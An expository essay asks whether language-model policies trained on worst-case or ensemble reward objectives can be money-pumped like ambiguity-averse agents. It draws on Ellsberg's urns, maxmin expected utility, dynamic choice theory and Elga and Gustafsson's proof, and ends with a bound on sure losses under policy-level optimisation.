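# Can policies trained on pessimistic or ensemble objectives be money-pumped?

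## Worst-case objectives and the four ways of choosing over time

In decision theory, the textbook rule for choosing under uncertainty ranks options by expected utility, which is the average value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. For agents that have no single set of probabilities they trust, economists have proposed a more cautious rule, which calculates each option's expected utility under several candidate sets and ranks the options by the lowest result. An agent following this rule can reverse its preferences as it learns, in ways it could have foreseen, and a trader who times offers well can turn the reversal into a certain loss for the agent.

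Some AI researchers now train systems on similar objectives, such as the lowest score an answer receives from any of several reward models. But training produces a fixed policy, which need not repeat the worst-case calculation each time it acts, so it is unclear whether the trained policy has the same vulnerability.

Suppose a manufacturer uses a trained software agent to buy parts. The agent holds $41 of credit with a trader in second-hand equipment. The trader offers to swap the credit for lot A, a crate of circuit boards worth $100 if they work and nothing if they don't. The trader chose lot A by tossing a fair coin to decide between a working crate and a dead one, so its chance of working is one half. A second crate, lot B, comes from a supplier with no track record, and the agent knows only that its chance of working is between 20% and 80%. A laboratory has tested both lots and will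 announce only whether the two results match. After the announcement, the trader will offer $40 of credit to take lot A back. The agent knows this schedule in advance, and the trader knows no more than the agent.

An agent that goes by the worst case values lot A at $50, which is more than $41, so it swaps. The laboratory then announces whether the results match. If they match, lot A works exactly when lot B works, so its chance of working is now anywhere from 20% to 80% and its worst-case value is $20. If they differ, lot A works exactly when lot B fails, which gives the same range. In either case the agent sells lot A for $40 and ends up with a dollar less than if it had refused both offers.

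### Policies, reward models and why developers use several

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation or history. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its policy scores well on some objective.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant way of fitting language models to what users intend. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use those comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a score meant to track human approval. An algorithm then adjusts the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting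 model.

The reward model is only an estimate, and optimisation readily exploits its errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the usual symptoms: repetitive, wordy or stylistically overdone answers that score well but that people dislike. The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As optimisation went on, the score on the small model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the early rise as proportional to the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point.

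One remedy is to train several reward models and make the policy satisfy all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Their worst-case rule scores a response $a$ to a prompt $q$ by its harshest judge:

$$R_{\text{WCO}}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a).$$

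A response that only four of the five models overrate gains nothing under this rule. Averaging the five scores doesn't give this protection, because one model's large overestimate can raise the average.

Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the preference labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they picked the best-scoring of up to 12,500 candidate responses, the worst-case rule showed no overoptimisation, while the average overoptimised on the noisy labels. When they trained the policy by reinforcement learning, the worst-case rule reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small drift penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, and performance fell noticeably.

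These results come from small models, with another model in place of the human judges, and ensembles have a known weakness. Their members can share a mistake, in which case the minimum is mistaken too; *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that this happens even when the members differ in their pretraining. Hahami and colleagues add that the strict minimum discards everything except the lowest score, which helps explain why it can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are alike. They treat pessimism as a matter of degree, with the formula

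$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average runs over the possible rewards $r$ for one response. With $\beta$ very large this is the ordinary mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero it becomes the minimum. The strict version is still in use in research: *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest reward across an ensemble in a method that trains the policy on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

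An ensemble objective is any training target built from several models instead of one. The models may be reward models, as here, or world models, which predict how the environment responds to an action.

### Ellsberg's urns and the maxmin rule

The theory of worst-case choice long predates this work, and examples with balls in urns still motivate research on unknown odds. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that many reasonable people make and that no assignment of probabilities can explain. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) sets out the two-urn case. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a named urn has a named colour. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to bet on the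 urn whose mix they know.

No single probability $p$ of red in the unknown urn fits both of this person's preferences. The preference about red requires $p < \tfrac12$, and the preference about black requires $1-p < \tfrac12$, that is, $p > \tfrac12$. The person dislikes betting on unknown odds, whichever color the bet is on. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Experiments have confirmed both preferences. The second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize for yellow added to each bet, yet this addition reverses the preference.

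Worst-case reasoning reproduces the whole pattern:

| Bet, paying $100 | Chance of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Red or black, known urn | 1/2 | $50 |
| Red or black, unknown urn | 0 to 1 | $0 |
| Red, three-colour urn | 1/3 | $33 |
| Black, three-colour urn | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow, three-colour urn | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| Black or yellow, three-colour urn | 2/3 | $67 |

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form in 1989. The agent has a utility function $u$ and a set of probability distributions, here numbered by $k$, and it chooses the option $a$ that solves

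$$\max_a \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_k[u(a)].$$

Under this formula, the agent calculates the average utility of each option $a$ under each distribution $k$, then picks the option whose lowest average is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four are similar to the ordinary axioms. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, holds that if two bets are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. With the unknown urn, the mixture can be strictly better. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so its worst-case expected payoff rises from zero to $50.

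Many people find the rule too cautious because it ignores everything about an option except its lowest average. Its resemblance to an ensemble objective matters more here. If a reward model or a world model replaces each distribution, the two formulas look alike. However, Coste and colleagues take the minimum for each response before averaging, while the rule averages first, and this difference matters.

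### How learning turns a preference round

The purchasing agent was dynamically inconsistent. It preferred one plan at the start and another when it reached a later choice. Yet it knew beforehand that the laboratory would announce either a match or a mismatch, and it knew what it would prefer after each.

Let $q$ be the chance that lot B works. An agent with a set of distributions ordinarily updates each of them on what it learns, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. After a match, the chance that lot A works is $q$, which is lowest at 0.2. After a mismatch, it is $1-q$, which is lowest when $q$ is 0.8. The reversal occurs because the agent uses a different worst-case $q$ after each announcement. Each announcement has probability one half, so the chance that lot A works averages $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$ for every $q$, which is why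 lot A looked safe at the start. An agent with one fixed $q$ could not value the crate at less than $40 after both announcements, because the two values must average $50.

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, model the worst case as a game against a bookie who chooses the distribution. In those terms, a bookie who must choose before the announcement cannot change lot A's value, but one who may choose afterwards can always cut it to $20.

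A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent gives up, for no gain, what it could have kept for free. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract back and $60 less. The purchasing agent's ranking is consistent at any one moment, with no such cycle, but it changes between two moments, and the trader profits from that change.

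A money pump requires a sure loss, meaning that the agent follows one course when another, available all along, would have left it better off however things turned out. Ending with $40 instead of $41, match or mismatch, is a sure loss. Other losses are not enough. If the agent had kept lot A and found the boards dead, it would have lost $41 on a gamble that might have brought it $100. If the trader had secretly seen the laboratory's results and bought lot A back only when it worked, the agent would have lost to someone better informed. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance and that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the agent lacks.

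### Myopic, naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether an agent loses anything from a reversal depends on how it deals with its own future choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who wants a decent retirement but, at each chance to save, would rather spend the money on a small indulgence.

A myopic worker considers each payday on its own, compares this month's contribution with this month's treat, and spends. A naive worker spends today and plans to save from next month on, without asking whether next month will feel any different. A sophisticated worker predicts the temptation to spend and guards against it, perhaps by signing up for automatic deductions that are hard to undo. A resolute worker decides once to save and does so every payday, even though spending still looks better on the day.

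The same four agents now face the trader's offers. The myopic agent swaps its credit for lot A because $50 is more than $41, then sells because $40 is more than $20. The naive agent makes the same trades, but it swaps because its best available plan is to swap and hold, and it abandons that plan after the announcement. Both finish with $40. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would sell after swapping and end with $40, so it keeps its $41. The resolute agent swaps, ignores the second offer and keeps the crate, with an even chance of $100. Foresight protects the sophisticated agent from these offers, but Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, construct others that exploit it.

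Resolute choice looks like the obvious way to avoid being money-pumped, but philosophers have been suspicious of it for decades. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued that reason sometimes requires sticking to a plan against one's present preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* objects that choosing against one's all-things-considered preference hardly makes sense, if "preference" means anything. It also suggests a charitable reading, on which the agent is not really free to choose at the later "choice points". This reading seems strained for people but may be close to literally true of a trained policy.

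### Why training leaves the question open

An optimiser that trains the purchasing agent by applying the maxmin formula to whole policies compares their worst-case scores before any trader appears. Refusing everything scores $41, and swapping and then selling scores $40. Swapping, then selling after one announcement and holding after the other, scores only $30, because some value of $q$ makes the crate a poor thing to hold in exactly the case where the agent holds it. Swapping and then holding, whatever the laboratory announces, scores $50, so the optimiser selects that policy.

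The manufacturer then deploys the trained policy. Given the history "swapped for lot A, results match, trader offers $40", the network outputs "refuse". It doesn't compute a minimum over $q$ at that step, so no new worst case prompts a sale. The policy therefore acts as a resolute agent would, but without needing willpower.

That is the most convenient case, in which training includes the trader's offers and takes the minimum over complete policies, and the agent calculates nothing further after deployment. Real systems can depart from each of these assumptions, and there are four answers to whether the money pump carries over to them. The most pessimistic, which Elga and Gustafsson's argument supports, is that an agent whose choices express ambiguity aversion will, under very general conditions, pay for something it could have kept for free, however carefully it looks ahead. The second is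 that a trained policy is safe because training has already chosen the whole plan and deployment only carries it out. The third is that the problem usually doesn't arise, because most ensemble objectives take the minimum at a point in the calculation where it can't make preferences reverse. The fourth is that training can itself produce myopic or sophisticated behaviour, so that a policy with fixed parameters still makes choices a trader can exploit.

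## The case that ambiguity-averse agents can be pumped

The sophisticated purchasing agent foresaw that it would sell the crate, so it never bought it and kept its $41. But Elga and Gustafsson argue that foresight isn't enough to protect an ambiguity-averse agent. They describe offers on which such an agent loses money because it looks ahead, and their proof doesn't depend on the maxmin rule or any other particular theory of choice under unknown odds.

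### A ticket on a fair coin

A single bet can show how agents lose both with and without foresight. A ticket pays $100 if proposition $H$, that a fair coin lands heads, is true. A second proposition, $U$, is unrelated to the coin, such as that a new drug will pass its trial. The agent knows only that the probability $q$ of $U$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Since the ticket depends only on the coin, a maxmin agent values it at $50.

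A referee learns both results and announces only whether $H$ and $U$ have the same truth value. Let $S$ be the proposition that they do. $S$ is true if the coin lands heads and the drug passes, or if the coin lands tails and the drug fails, so its probability is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$ whatever $q$ is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads becomes $\tfrac12 q \div \tfrac12 = q$ after a match and $1-q$ after a mismatch, just as it did for lot A.

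Before the announcement, the chance of heads was exactly one half. After either announcement, it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so the ticket's worst-case value is $20. This is called dilation, which occurs when the set of probabilities for an event widens whatever one learns from an observation.

Dilation occurs because the agent knows that it has received evidence about the coin, but not which way the evidence points. If $q$ is 0.8, a match is good evidence for heads, and if $q$ is 0.2, a match is equally good evidence for tails. Each time, a maxmin agent adopts the interpretation that makes the ticket worth less.

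A trader who knows no more than the agent offers to sell the ticket for $49. A myopic or naive agent with $49 in cash buys it, because it values the ticket at $50. After the referee makes the announcement, the agent values the ticket at $20, so it sells the ticket back to the trader for $21. The agent has lost $28 however the coin landed, and the trader has the ticket again.

A sophisticated agent would refuse to buy, but the trader can still exploit one that already owns the ticket. The agent knows that the referee is about to speak and that the trader will then offer $21 for the ticket, which it would accept. The trader offers to keep the referee quiet for $28. If the agent refuses, it expects to end up with $21. If it pays, it keeps a ticket worth $50, which leaves it with $22 after the payment, so it pays. However the coin lands, the agent would have been $28 better off if it had refused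 to pay, listened to the announcement, turned down the $21 and kept the ticket.

An agent that hasn't heard the announcement still values the ticket at $50 and would turn down the $21 offer, so the offer does no harm on its own. The agent pays to avoid hearing the announcement because it would sell the ticket if it heard it.

### Two preferences that force a reversal

The ticket example relies on the maxmin rule and on updating every probability in the set. To cover other theories of ambiguity aversion, including any not yet proposed, Elga and Gustafsson start from preferences between bets, without specifying how the agent represents its uncertainty.

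Write $b_H$ for a bet that pays a prize if $H$ is true, and $b_{\text{not-}H}$ for a bet that pays the same prize if $H$ is false. The agent is ambiguity-averse, in the sense the proof needs, if for some prize it has both of these preferences:

$$b_H \succ b_U \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_{\text{not-}H} \succ b_{\text{not-}U}.$$

The first preference alone might only mean that the agent thinks $H$ likelier than $U$. The two preferences together show that it would rather have its prize depend on $H$ than on $U$, whichever side of the bet it takes. In Elga and Gustafsson's medical example, an established operation has a 50% chance of curing a patient. Two other operations are untried, and the patient knows only that exactly one of them would work. A patient who prefers the established operation to each of the untried ones has both preferences. If $H$ is instead the proposition with the less clear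 odds, the same preferences express a liking for ambiguity, so the proof covers that attitude too.

The other main premise is a principle called Learning Elimination. Once an agent learns that a proposition is true, its preference between two bets depends only on what they pay in the cases that remain possible. The paper's example is a lottery that draws one number from 1 to 500. If you learn that the number was either 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on 5 and on 18.

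Learning Elimination is weaker than Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's three-colour preferences violate. The sure-thing principle restricts preferences before the agent has learned anything: if two bets pay the same in some event, the size of that shared payment shouldn't affect which bet the agent prefers. Assuming this principle would beg the question against anyone who thinks Ellsberg's choices are reasonable. Learning Elimination applies only after the agent has ruled out the other cases, and it is compatible with many theories that reject or weaken the sure-thing principle.

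The proof again uses $S$, the proposition that $H$ and $U$ have the same truth value. With a prize of $100, the four bets pay as follows:

| Case | $b_H$ | $b_U$ | $b_{\text{not-}H}$ | $b_{\text{not-}U}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ true: both true | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| $S$ true: both false | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| $S$ false: only $H$ true | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| $S$ false: only $U$ true | $0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

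When $S$ is true, a bet on $H$ is as good as a bet on $U$, and a bet against $H$ is as good as a bet against $U$. When $S$ is false, a bet on $H$ pays the same as a bet against $U$, and a bet on $U$ pays the same as a bet against $H$.

Suppose the agent learns that $S$ is false. Either it still strictly prefers the bet against $H$ to the bet against $U$, or it now finds the bet against $U$ at least as good.

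If it still prefers the bet against $H$, then by Learning Elimination it also prefers the bet on $U$ to the bet on $H$, because the bet on $U$ pays the same as the bet against $H$ in the cases that remain. If it had learned that $S$ was true, it would have been indifferent between the bets on $H$ and $U$. So its original preference for the bet on $H$ disappears whatever it learns.

Suppose the agent learns that $S$ is false and then finds the bet against $U$ at least as good as the bet against $H$. It has lost its other original preference, which was strictly for the bet against $H$. It would also lose that preference on learning that $S$ is true, because the two bets would then pay the same.

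The agent must therefore give up one of the two preferences, and it can foresee this before it learns anything. The maxmin agent gives up both. At the start it values a bet on or against $H$ at $50, and a bet on or against $U$ at $20. After either announcement it values all four bets at $20.

Learning Elimination doesn't apply to propositions that the agent treats as negligible, as an ordinary gambler ignores events of probability zero. But the agent can't treat either $S$ or its falsity as negligible. If it treated $S$ as negligible, it would be indifferent between the bet on $H$ ($b_H$) and the bet against $U$ ($b_{\text{not-}U}$), and between the bet on $U$ ($b_U$) and the bet against $H$ ($b_{\text{not-}H}$). Since it prefers $b_H$ to $b_U$, it would then prefer $b_{\text{not-}U}$ to $b_{\text{not-}H}$, which contradicts the second condition. It can't treat the falsity of $S$ as negligible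 either, because $b_{\text{not-}H}$ and $b_{\text{not-}U}$ differ only when $S$ is false, and the agent isn't indifferent between them.

### From the reversal to a sure loss

Let $X$ be the bet that the agent prefers at first, and $Y$ the one it finds at least as good after either announcement. Elga and Gustafsson turn this into a loss by adding small penalties. A "souring" of a bet is the same bet with a certain penalty that the agent cares about, such as a small fee. $X^-$ is $X$ with one such penalty, and $X^{--}$ is $X$ with two. If the penalties are small enough, the agent still prefers $X^{--}$ to $Y$ at the start. After either announcement, it strictly prefers $Y$ to $X^-$, since the first penalty breaks any tie.

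They then set out two decision trees, one for sophisticated agents and one for naive and myopic agents. In the second tree, $Y^+$ is a slightly improved version of $Y$ that the agent still finds less attractive than $X^-$ at the start.

| | Tree for sophisticated agents | Tree for naive and myopic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts with | $X^-$ (the ticket) | $Y^+$ ($49) |
| First offer | Swap for $X^{--}$ and hear nothing (pay $28 for silence) | Swap for $X^-$ (buy the ticket) |
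| Announcement comes | Only if the agent refuses | Only if the agent accepts |
| Second offer, after either announcement | Swap $X^-$ for $Y$ (sell for $21) | Swap $X^-$ for $Y$ (sell for $21) |
| Agent ends with | $X^{--}$ (the ticket, less $28) | $Y$ ($21) |
| By refusing every offer, it would have kept | $X^-$ (the ticket) | $Y^+$ ($49) |

In the second tree, a myopic agent accepts the first offer because it prefers $X^-$ to $Y^+$. A naive agent also accepts, because its favourite plan is to get $X^-$ and keep it. Both agents then trade $X^-$ for $Y$.

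For the sophisticated agent, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent rationally refuses the first offer. It can then reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally, so it will choose rationally there too and take $Y$. The agent can foresee this, and it prefers $X^{--}$ to $Y$, so it should have accepted the first offer. This contradicts the assumption that refusing was rational.

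This reasoning avoids a standard objection to backward induction, which solves a sequence of choices by starting from the last one. Ken Binmore objected in 1987 that the method often requires agents to expect rational behaviour at points that only an irrational choice could lead to. Backward induction doesn't require this in the tree for sophisticated agents, because no choices follow once the agent accepts the first offer.

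Ellsberg wrote in 1961 that ambiguity-averse behaviour need not amount to "throwing away utility". Elga and Gustafsson conclude that, under very general conditions, it does. The loss in their proof may be only a cent, because the penalty just has to be small enough to preserve the agent's preferences. The loss on the ticket is $28 because the maxmin agent's valuation drops so far.

### What the argument assumes

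The conditions are general, but they do exclude some agents. Besides the two ambiguity preferences, the argument assumes the following:

- The agent can rank any two bets, and its rankings are transitive, both before and after it learns something. Some theories of unknown odds, such as Isaac Levi's and Truman Bewley's, allow an agent to have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. The proof doesn't apply to these agents, though Gustafsson argues elsewhere that they too are open to money pumps.
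- Its tastes for outcomes stay the same, and it knows both its own preferences and the choices it will face.
- It obeys Learning Elimination.
- It always dislikes a penalty, and for any preference there is some penalty too small to overturn it. This excludes an agent that uses ambiguity only to break exact ties. Such an agent wouldn't pay a cent to avoid ambiguity, and its rational behaviour can match that of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.
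- At each point that it can reach without an irrational choice, it chooses by the preferences it has there. A sophisticated agent also predicts this.

Resolute agents reject the last of these. A resolute holder of the ticket declines to pay for silence, hears the announcement and refuses the $21, because it had planned to keep the ticket. A resolute agent with $49 buys the ticket and also keeps it. Elga and Gustafsson mention resoluteness only in footnotes, which cite its defenders and criticisms by Wlodek Rabinowicz and by Gustafsson.

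### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument that ambiguity-averse agents lose by their choices over time is several decades old. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, made it against theories that drop the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with a common third one shouldn't change which one the agent prefers. As Elga and Gustafsson describe the result, these agents can make a series of choices that leaves them with a lottery they initially ranked below something they could have guaranteed themselves. Seidenfeld's proof relies on lotteries with externally fixed probabilities and on a strong form of backward induction. The journal's *Editors Note* presents the article as a case for giving up complete rankings rather than independence, as Levi had proposed.

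Epstein and Le Breton's *Dynamically consistent beliefs must be Bayesian* (1993) keeps a modified version of Savage's axioms without the sure-thing principle, adds dynamic consistency, and proves that the agent must then act on a single probability distribution. Ambiguity-averse agents who accept the other axioms must therefore be dynamically inconsistent. This establishes that their preferences can reverse, but showing that the reversal leads to a loss takes a further argument. Some of the axioms are also open to dispute. One of them, which Elga and Gustafsson's proof doesn't use, implies that an agent's view of which event is more likely can't depend on the size of the prize.

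### Dominated choices and unwanted information

Economists disagree about whether such results should embarrass ambiguity-averse people. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that they should. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, on which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed, without learning any new facts. The choices Ellsberg described look reasonable one at a time, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make them would be ashamed to see where they lead when information arrives between choices.

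Their examples use Ellsberg's three-colour urn, but with black as the colour known to make up a third of the balls. With a $10 prize, a maxmin agent values a bet on "black or yellow" at $3.33 and a bet on "red or yellow" at $6.67. Suppose it can either have the first bet free or pay a small fee for a different arrangement. Under this arrangement, it hears whether the ball is yellow. If so, it wins $10, and if not, it then chooses whether to bet on black or red. A naive agent pays the fee, intending to choose red. But once it hears that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red could be zero while the chance of black is at least a third, so it chooses black. It has paid for a bet it could have had free, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a dominated choice because the agent ends up with less money whichever ball is drawn.

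A sophisticated agent avoids this mistake but makes a choice they find nearly as strange. When it is offered a bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", it turns down the chance to hear first whether the ball is yellow. They say a statistician who declined to look at free data should feel "rather embarrassed".

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the first charge, that naive choice is irrational because it leads to dominated outcomes, but rejects the second. An agent may turn down information without being averse to it. In the urn example, learning about the ball also prevents the agent from carrying out its plan, which it values more than the information. Siniscalchi compares this to choosing an even chance of $10 or nothing over a certain $2, which doesn't show a taste for risk because the gamble also has a much higher average payoff.

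Testing whether an agent dislikes information itself would require letting it commit to a plan whether or not it receives the information. An agent that could commit would never pay to avoid information, since it could always choose a plan that ignored it. Siniscalchi makes the information useful by changing the example so that only an agent told about the ball can arrange to win on both red and yellow. If the agent can commit, being told raises the value of its best plan from $3.33 to $6.67. If it can't, it foresees that it will switch to black, so being told is worth nothing to it.

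Al-Najjar and Weinstein also criticise ambiguity-averse agents that do stick to their plans. Suppose the agent can pay $3 to add a $10 prize for yellow, and will then choose black or red if the ball isn't yellow. Its best plan is to pay and choose red. If the extra prize costs $4, its best plan is to decline and choose black. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent, yet it chooses differently. This looks like the sunk cost fallacy. Siniscalchi replies that the cost affects the later choice only by determining which plan is best at the start.

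Even so, Siniscalchi shares some of the discomfort. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed that an agent keep to its plan by discarding, when it updates, the probability distributions that would make it deviate. In one of Siniscalchi's examples, an agent following their method learns that a ball isn't yellow. It is left with a set of distributions in one decision problem and a single distribution in another, although the two problems differ only in the prize it would have received for yellow. Such an agent violates Learning Elimination, so the pumps don't work on it, but its uncertainty now depends on the prizes as well as on its information.

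The title refers to a conflict among three goals. Economists would like a theory that allows every attitude to ambiguity, makes choices depend only on what can still happen, and has agents carry out their original plans, but no theory can fully do all three. Siniscalchi gives up the third. He regards embarrassment about this as a matter of taste and writes that "I, for one, do not" feel any. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing real weaknesses in the standard theory, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

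The dispute depends partly on what counts as an available option. Al-Najjar and Weinstein wrote that sophistication "escapes the paradox of choosing dominated acts", yet Elga and Gustafsson's sophisticated agent pays $28 for a ticket it already holds. On Siniscalchi's view, keeping the ticket for free was never a real option, because the agent would have sold it after the announcement. Elga and Gustafsson count it as an option because the agent could have refused every offer. Siniscalchi's view may well be the better one for judging whether the agent reasoned badly, but the agent's owner loses $28 on either view and would have done better with a system that kept the ticket.

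Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that ambiguity aversion is a habit from situations in which an opponent can rig the odds, and that people misapply it to bets on urns. Siniscalchi doubts that so many experimental subjects, in so many countries, are making the same mistake. Whoever is right about people, ambiguity aversion is less likely to be a mistake in AI training. Optimisation tends to produce responses that a reward model overrates, so a developer who assumes the worst about any one model is dealing with something close to rigged odds. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the pessimism in training, and they can't dismiss the money pumps by saying that their systems should stop being ambiguity-averse.

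### Why the argument might reach trained policies

The agents in these proofs have preferences and know what they are, but a trader can also pump a system without preferences, which may describe a neural network that buys parts. The system only has to pay $49 for the ticket before the announcement and be willing to sell it for $21 after either a match or a mismatch. Any system that does this loses $28, whether it calculates a minimum over probabilities, absorbed the pattern during training or follows a table of instructions that someone typed in. The other pump requires even less, since a system loses as soon as it pays $28 for silence.

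A money pump works on a pattern of behaviour, however the pattern arose, and this is the strongest reason to extend the argument beyond the agents it was written for. Writers on AI often put the point in behavioural terms. *There are no coherence theorems*, a sceptical essay on what such arguments prove, collects several examples, including the claim that anyone who avoids certain "qualitatively destructive behaviors" will act as if they had a utility function.

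Fixed parameters don't by themselves make a trained system safe. A fixed policy can sell the ticket as reliably as a deliberating agent, and will sell it again each time the trader returns. Refuting Elga and Gustafsson's conclusion about irrationality wouldn't protect the system's owner either. They acknowledge that there are many objections to inferring "this agent is irrational" from "this agent can be exploited", but the trader only needs the agent to be exploitable.

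Under the behavioural version, ambiguity aversion alone isn't enough to predict the pattern. A policy might pay up to $50 for the ticket before the announcement, offer no more than $20 for one afterwards, and still refuse $21 for a ticket it had bought earlier. A maxmin agent would give the first two responses, but the third prevents the policy from being pumped. Such a policy violates Learning Elimination, because it treats the same ticket differently depending on how it came to own it. This may be a lapse in reasoning for a person, but a network that takes its whole history as input can easily do it if training rewarded it for doing so.

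## The case that a trained policy keeps to its plan

Whether training rewards a network for keeping a ticket it has bought depends on what the optimiser compares. Under a policy-level minimum, the optimiser averages the results of everything a policy does under each model in the ensemble, takes the lowest average as the policy's score, and looks for the policy with the highest score. It never recalculates the worst case after the referee's announcement, so it never arrives at the $20 valuation that makes a maxmin agent sell.

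### Scoring whole plans

In the coin-ticket case, the agent starts with $49 in cash, and the models differ only in $q$, the chance that the drug passes its trial. The table gives each plan's average gain or loss, and the lowest that average can be for $q$ between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Plan | Average result | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the ticket | $0 | $0 |
| Buy and hold | $50 − $49 | +$1 |
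| Buy and sell back | $21 − $49 | −$28 |
| Buy, sell after a match, hold after a mismatch | $10.50 + $50 × (1 − *q*) − $49 | −$28.50 |

Under the last plan, the agent gets $21 half the time and otherwise keeps a ticket that wins with probability $1-q$. The opposite plan, selling after a mismatch and holding after a match, has the same lowest value.

Buying the ticket and holding it scores highest, so the optimiser selects that plan, just as it selected holding the circuit boards. When the trader offers $21 for the ticket, the deployed network does not sell.

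The same scoring keeps an agent that already owns the ticket from paying $28 for silence. A sophisticated agent pays because it takes for granted that it will later sell the ticket. The optimiser chooses both the earlier and the later response, so it can plan to refuse to pay and keep the ticket, which is worth $50.

A gradient method can take a policy from always selling to always holding because it adjusts both responses together. Changing only one response gives a lower score than selling every time, as the last row of the table shows. At the start, every $q$ gives the same score. Suppose the optimiser uses $q = 0.2$. The ticket is then worth $80 after a mismatch, so the optimiser makes the policy hold more often there. This makes $q = 0.8$ the worst case, under which the ticket is worth $80 after a match, so the optimiser raises the chance of holding there too. It keeps alternating between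 the two models, and the policy moves towards holding every time. If the policy holds with probability $h$ after either announcement, it ends up with $21 + 29h$ dollars on average, whatever $q$ is.

Two principles conflict in this example, as Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Reduction requires an agent to rank plans as it would rank the one-off bets they amount to. Consequentialism requires each choice to depend only on what could still happen. An ambiguity-averse agent that satisfies both can't always carry out the plan it ranked highest. Under a policy-level minimum, the optimiser satisfies Reduction because it scores policies only by their results. The trained policy violates Consequentialism wherever the best plan requires it to.

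Natural selection, like training, favours behaviour according to its overall results, and it also seems to produce agents that keep to their plans. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* (Sadowski and Sarver, 2026) presents an evolutionary model in which optimal behaviour is dynamically consistent and systematically violates consequentialism.

### A bound on the sure loss

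The result doesn't depend on the numbers in the ticket example. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ under model $k$, and let $J(\pi) = \min_k J_k(\pi)$ be its policy-level minimum. Suppose another available policy $\pi'$ pays at least $d$ more than $\pi$ in every state, meaning however the coin, the drug trial and everything else turn out. A difference that holds in every state also holds in every average over states, so $J_k(\pi') \ge J_k(\pi) + d$ for every model. The lowest average must then rise by at least $d$ too:

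$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + d.$$

If the optimiser finds a policy within $e$ of the best achievable score, then $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi') - e$. Combining the two inequalities gives $d \le e$, so any sure loss from the policy is at most $e$. In every state, buying the ticket and selling it back leaves the agent $28 worse off than declining, so an optimiser that gets within $5 of the best score can't return that policy.

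The proof holds whichever model is right, and even if none is, but it requires the trader's game to be part of training. If the game appears in a fraction $p$ of training episodes, a sure loss of $d$ in the game lowers the average score by only $pd$, and the bound becomes $d \le e/p$. For example, if it appears in one episode in a thousand and the policy is within 10 cents of the best score, the bound allows a sure loss of up to $100. The $28 pump would lower the average by less than three cents, so an optimiser could easily fail to remove it. There is no bound for offers that never appear in training.

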